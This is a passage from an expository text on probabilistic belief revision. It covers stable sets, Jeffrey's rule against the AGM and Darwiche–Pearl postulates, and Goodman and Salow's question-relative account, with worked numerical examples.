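In other words, X stays probable on any supposition compatible with it. The hardest test is a Y that contains the least probable world w in X and everything outside X. X passes if B(w) / (B(w) + B(outside X)) is greater than r, which means that

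B(w) > r / (1 − r) × B(outside X).

If r is 1/2, each world in X must be more probable than all the worlds outside X combined, the same condition Flaminio and colleagues found.

If every world has positive probability, one of any two stable sets must contain the other. If neither did, each would have a world that the other lacks, and each of these two worlds would have to be more probable than the other, which is impossible. So there is a smallest stable set, and the agent can believe whatever is true in all of its worlds.

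In the running example, with r at 1/2, world 11 is not stable by itself because its probability of 0.4 is less than the 0.6 total for the other worlds. Worlds 11 and 10 are not stable together because 10 has a probability of 0.3, which only equals the total for the worlds outside the set. The smallest stable set contains 11, 10 and 01, so the agent believes that at least one light is on.

In a fair lottery, only the set of all worlds is stable, so the agent believes only what is certain. Leitgeb finds this sensible, because equal probabilities give the agent little indication of what to believe.

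### How far to raise a sentence

Delgrande and colleagues use stable sets to decide how far Jeffrey's rule should raise a sentence's probability. They set r at 1/2 and give every world a positive probability. The smallest stable set forms the first level of a plausibility ranking, the smallest stable set among the remaining worlds forms the second, and so on.

Let M be the set of A-worlds on the first level that contains any A-worlds. According to the AGM postulates, an agent that learns A should believe whatever is true in every world in M. Therefore, if Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of A to s, M must become the smallest stable set.

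For M to be stable, each world w in M must end up more probable than everything outside M:

s × B(w) / B(A) > 1 − s × B(M) / B(A).

Rearranging this gives a lower bound,

s > B(A) / (B(w) + B(M)),

where w is the least probable world in M. The bound is always below 1, because w was already more probable than all the A-worlds outside M combined.

For M to be the smallest stable set, no smaller set X inside it can be stable. The least probable world x in X must therefore not be more probable than everything outside X. The same algebra gives an upper bound for each X:

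s ≤ B(A) / (B(x) + B(X)).

In their main example, A is true in worlds w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and w<sub>4</sub>, and has a probability of 0.75.

| World | A | Prior | s = 0.82 | s = 0.85 | s = 0.92 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w<sub>1</sub> | true | 0.40 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.491 | 0.507 |
| w<sub>2</sub> | true | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.283 | 0.307 | 0.317 |
| w<sub>3</sub> | false | 0.25 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.080 | 0.050 |
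| w<sub>4</sub> | true | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Worlds left open | | w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>, w<sub>3</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>, w<sub>3</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> | w<sub>1</sub> |

M contains w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, so s must exceed 0.75 / (0.25 + 0.65) = 0.833. The only smaller set that matters is w<sub>1</sub> alone, so s must not exceed 0.75 / (0.40 + 0.40) = 0.9375. If s is 0.82, the agent becomes more confident in A but does not yet believe it. If s is 0.95, the agent believes A but no longer considers w<sub>2</sub> possible, although A is true there.

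Sometimes no value of s works. Suppose A is true in two worlds with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and false in a third with probability 0.25. Because the last two worlds are equally probable, only the set of all three is stable, and M contains the first two. The lower bound is 0.75 / (0.25 + 0.75) and the upper bound is 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.5), so s would have to be greater than 0.75 and at most 0.75. Any increase in A's probability makes the agent believe that the first world is actual.

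For "the lights are not both on" in the running example, M contains 10 and 01, so s must exceed 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.857, and has no upper bound below 1. If s is 0.9, the agent believes that exactly one light is on. The same revision made an agent with a fixed threshold of 0.9 give up "at least one light is on", but the agent that uses stable sets keeps this belief because its effective threshold has dropped to 0.75, the probability of its new strongest belief.

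The agent can also correct a mistake. World 11 still has a probability of 0.1, so if the agent later sees both lights on, it only has to raise that probability above 0.5 to believe what it sees.

The rule also works when the new sentence contradicts an earlier belief. In a medical example from Delgrande and colleagues, an agent believes that a patient has no arthritis, sore back or swollen fingers, and gives a sore back a probability of 0.165. To accept that the patient has a sore back, the agent must raise this probability above 0.866 but no higher than 0.94. After raising it to 0.9, the agent believes that the patient has a sore back and either has arthritis or does not have swollen fingers.

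The user still has to choose s. Delgrande and colleagues favour the smallest value that makes the agent accept A, in keeping with minimal change. But s must be greater than the lower bound, so if A was not already believed, there is no smallest value.

### Which postulates hold

Delgrande and colleagues report that all the AGM postulates except Inclusion and Superexpansion hold whenever s is above the lower bound. (They amend Success and Consistency so that an agent ignores a contradiction.) Inclusion and Superexpansion, which limit what new beliefs the agent can form, also hold if s respects the upper bounds. They can fail when s exceeds those bounds, as 0.95 does in the table. Delgrande and colleagues suggest that these two postulates may be too strict for probabilistic beliefs.

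Subexpansion also requires the agent to use the same s for both revisions. Suppose C is true only in w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>. Raising A to 0.95 leaves only w<sub>1</sub> open, but raising "A and C" to 0.75, which is within the bounds for that sentence, leaves both worlds open. Using a single value close to 1 would solve this problem, but high values are the most likely to violate Inclusion.

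The AGM postulates do not constrain how the ranking itself changes. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four conditions for this in 1997. When an agent learns A:

1. Any two A-worlds keep their relative order.
2. Any two worlds where A is false keep their relative order.
3. An A-world that was ahead of a world where A is false stays ahead of it.
4. An A-world that was level with or ahead of a world where A is false does not fall behind it.

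Jeffrey's rule can violate the first condition even when it raises the probability of A, because a level based on stable sets can contain worlds with different probabilities, and the revision can split it. If the ranking followed the probabilities, the rule would satisfy all four conditions whenever it raised A. Delgrande and colleagues add four much less probable worlds to their main example, in the proportions 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. A is false only in the second, and the first three are on the same level. Raising A to 0.9 changes the proportions to 0.54, 0.10, 0.24 and 0.12, which puts the first world on a level of its own. The first and third worlds, where A is true, are then no longer on the same level, which violates the first condition.

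They prove weaker versions of the first three conditions, which require only that a world ahead of another does not fall behind it. These versions hold because worlds on earlier levels are more probable, and Jeffrey's rule does not reverse the order of probabilities in the cases these conditions cover.

The fourth condition can also fail, and they give no weaker version of it. Suppose the four added worlds have the proportions 0.50, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.12, and A is true in only the second and third. The first three are again on the same level. Raising A to 0.85 changes the proportions to 0.300, 0.272, 0.159 and 0.072, so the first two worlds now form a level ahead of the third. Learning A has therefore moved the third world, where A is true, behind the first, where A is false.

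Failing to satisfy the second condition may be an advantage. If an agent learns A and then learns something that contradicts A, the condition requires it to have the same beliefs as if it had never learned A. Delgrande and colleagues describe an agent that learns a conjunction of 1,000 claims and then discovers that one of them is wrong. Under the condition, the agent would lose what it had learned about the other 999.

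### Beliefs about probabilities

Zhuang, Delgrande and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Probabilistic Belief Revision*, obtain a more favourable result by making the agent's beliefs statements about probabilities, such as "A has a probability of at least 0.4" or "A is twice as probable as C". New information is another statement of this kind. The agent finds the largest parts of its belief set that are consistent with the new statement and selects the best of them. It keeps what the selected parts have in common, adds the new statement and draws the logical consequences. Zhuang and colleagues prove that a revision method satisfies the first six AGM postulates if and only if it has this form.

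A single distribution corresponds to a belief set that settles every probability. Suppose worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00 have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the agent learns that "the lights match" has a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6. If the agent still believes that 00 is twice as probable as 11 and that 10 and 01 are equally probable, the new probabilities are 0.1, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.2, the same as under Jeffrey's rule. Conditioning works the same way, except that the learned sentence gets a probability of 1.

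Imaging keeps different statements. When the agent in the running example images on "the kitchen light is on", it keeps "the hall light is on with probability 0.6", and these two statements together determine the new distribution. Conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and imaging therefore all satisfy the six basic postulates.

This is weaker support for the three rules than it may seem. Inclusion and Preservation have no effect when the new statement contradicts the old beliefs, and a complete distribution contradicts any statement it does not already satisfy. The two postulates therefore require only that the distribution stay the same when it already satisfies the new statement. So a rule satisfies all six postulates if it always returns a distribution that fits the new statement, makes no change when the old one already fits, and ignores differences in wording. The Leitgeb–Pettigrew rule also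 meets these conditions. Jeffrey imaging does not, because it can change the distribution even when the sentence keeps its old probability.

The postulates are much harder to satisfy when the beliefs are about the world. In Delgrande's earlier model, a sensor with known reliability reports A, and the agent updates by Bayes' rule. The agent then selects worlds from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a confidence level c. If two worlds are equally probable, it selects both or neither. It believes whatever is true in all the selected worlds, so its beliefs are closed under logical consequence, but Success, Inclusion, Preservation, Superexpansion and Subexpansion can all fail.

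Success can fail because one report may not be enough to make the agent accept a sentence. In Delgrande's example, with the threshold c at 0.9, two reports with reliability 0.8 raise a sentence's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.941, so the agent accepts it only after the second. If the sentence starts with a positive probability, the agent accepts it after enough reports.

Delgrande's counterexamples to Inclusion and Preservation can be restated using the lights.

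| World | Inclusion: before | After "kitchen on" | Preservation: before | After "hall on" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (both on) | 0.96 | 0.975 | 0.46 | 0.802 |
| 10 (kitchen only) | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.46 | 0.089 |
| 01 (hall only) | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.105 |
| 00 (both off) | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

In the Inclusion example, the confidence level c is 0.97 and the agent already believes that the kitchen light is on. Another report that it is on, with reliability 0.8, makes the agent believe that the hall light is on too, because world 11, where both lights are on, now reaches c by itself. In the Preservation example, c is 0.9 and the agent also starts out believing that the kitchen light is on. A report with reliability 0.9 that the hall light is on makes the agent believe that the hall light is on and stop believing that the kitchen light is on. More reports about the hall will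 never make it believe that both are on, because the probability of 11 approaches 0.885, which is below c.

The two papers' results are therefore compatible. Zhuang and colleagues apply the postulates to a belief set that contains all the probabilities, so news that changes any of them contradicts it. Delgrande applies the postulates to a summary that omits the probabilities. News can be consistent with this summary and still move a world across the cutoff, so Inclusion and Preservation can fail in more cases.

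The third and fourth Darwiche–Pearl postulates, in their original form about beliefs, both hold in this model, although Delgrande reports that only the third does. The third says that if an agent would believe A after learning C, it would also believe A after learning A and then C. The fourth says that if an agent would not believe "not A" after learning C, it would not believe "not A" after learning A and then C either. The fourth holds because the order of reports does not affect the final probabilities, and a report of A never raises the probability of a world where A is false or moves it ahead of a world where A is true.

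### Beliefs relative to a question

Preservation may be wrong even as an ideal. Goodman and Salow, in *Belief revision normalized*, describe a bag that contains either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If this person can ever come to believe that the bag has six red balls, some particular red draw must produce the belief. Suppose the next ball is black. This was compatible with the person's beliefs, since a bag with six red balls still often yields a black one. But one red and one black draw together count slightly against the belief, because they have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if the bag has six red balls and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it has five. The evidence is now slightly weaker than it was before the red draw, when the person did not yet hold the belief, so the person should give it up.

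Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, propose an account on which an agent can believe a sentence without being certain of it. The agent has beliefs relative to a question, which partitions the possible worlds into answers. It conditions on its evidence, ranks the answers by probability, and rules out an answer if the more probable ones have a total probability of at least a threshold t. Its beliefs are then closed under logical consequence, and each has a probability of at least t.

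They compare five principles, all of which follow from the AGM postulates. Reversing a belief means going from believing a sentence to believing its negation.

| What the agent learns | What it should not do | Threshold view | Goodman and Salow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something compatible with its beliefs | Give up a belief | can fail | can fail |
| Something compatible with its beliefs | Reverse a belief | can fail | can fail |
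| Something it already believed | Form a new belief | can fail | can fail |
| Something it already believed | Give up a belief | can fail | holds |
| Something it already believed | Reverse a belief | holds if t is above 0.618 | holds |

Suppose the threshold t for belief is 0.99 and someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The agent believes that this will take at most seven flips. If the agent learns that the first flip landed tails, it believes only that heads will take at most eight flips in total, so it has given up a belief after learning something compatible with that belief. If the agent instead learns that heads took at most seven flips, which it already believed, it forms the new belief that heads took at most six.

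Stable sets do not work well when a coin is flipped until it lands heads. If the coin is fair, the probability that it takes exactly n flips equals the probability that it takes more than n, so the agent can't even believe that it will land heads within 1,000 flips. Goodman and Salow cite a result by Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin that, whatever the coin's bias, stability allows no substantive belief about the number of flips except that there will be only one.

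Whether an agent reverses a belief can depend on the question. In another of their examples, a deck is 90% likely to be ordinary and 10% likely to consist of 52 aces of spades, and t is 0.85. If the question is whether the deck is ordinary, the agent believes that it is. Drawing an ace of spades is compatible with this belief, but it raises the probability of a trick deck to just above 0.85, so the agent reverses its belief. If the question also asks whether the card will be an ace of spades, the agent initially believes that it won't be. The draw then contradicts its beliefs, so the principle about compatible news no longer applies.

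Goodman and Salow prove that news compatible with an agent's beliefs never reverses any of them if evidence changes the relative probabilities of two answers to a question only by ruling one out. A sufficiently detailed question ensures that this condition holds, but too much detail can leave the agent with almost no beliefs. Before 100 flips of a fair coin, an agent can believe that there will be no more than 90 heads if the question is how many heads there will be. If the question is what the exact sequence of heads and tails will be, the agent can't rule out any answer, because all of them are equally probable.
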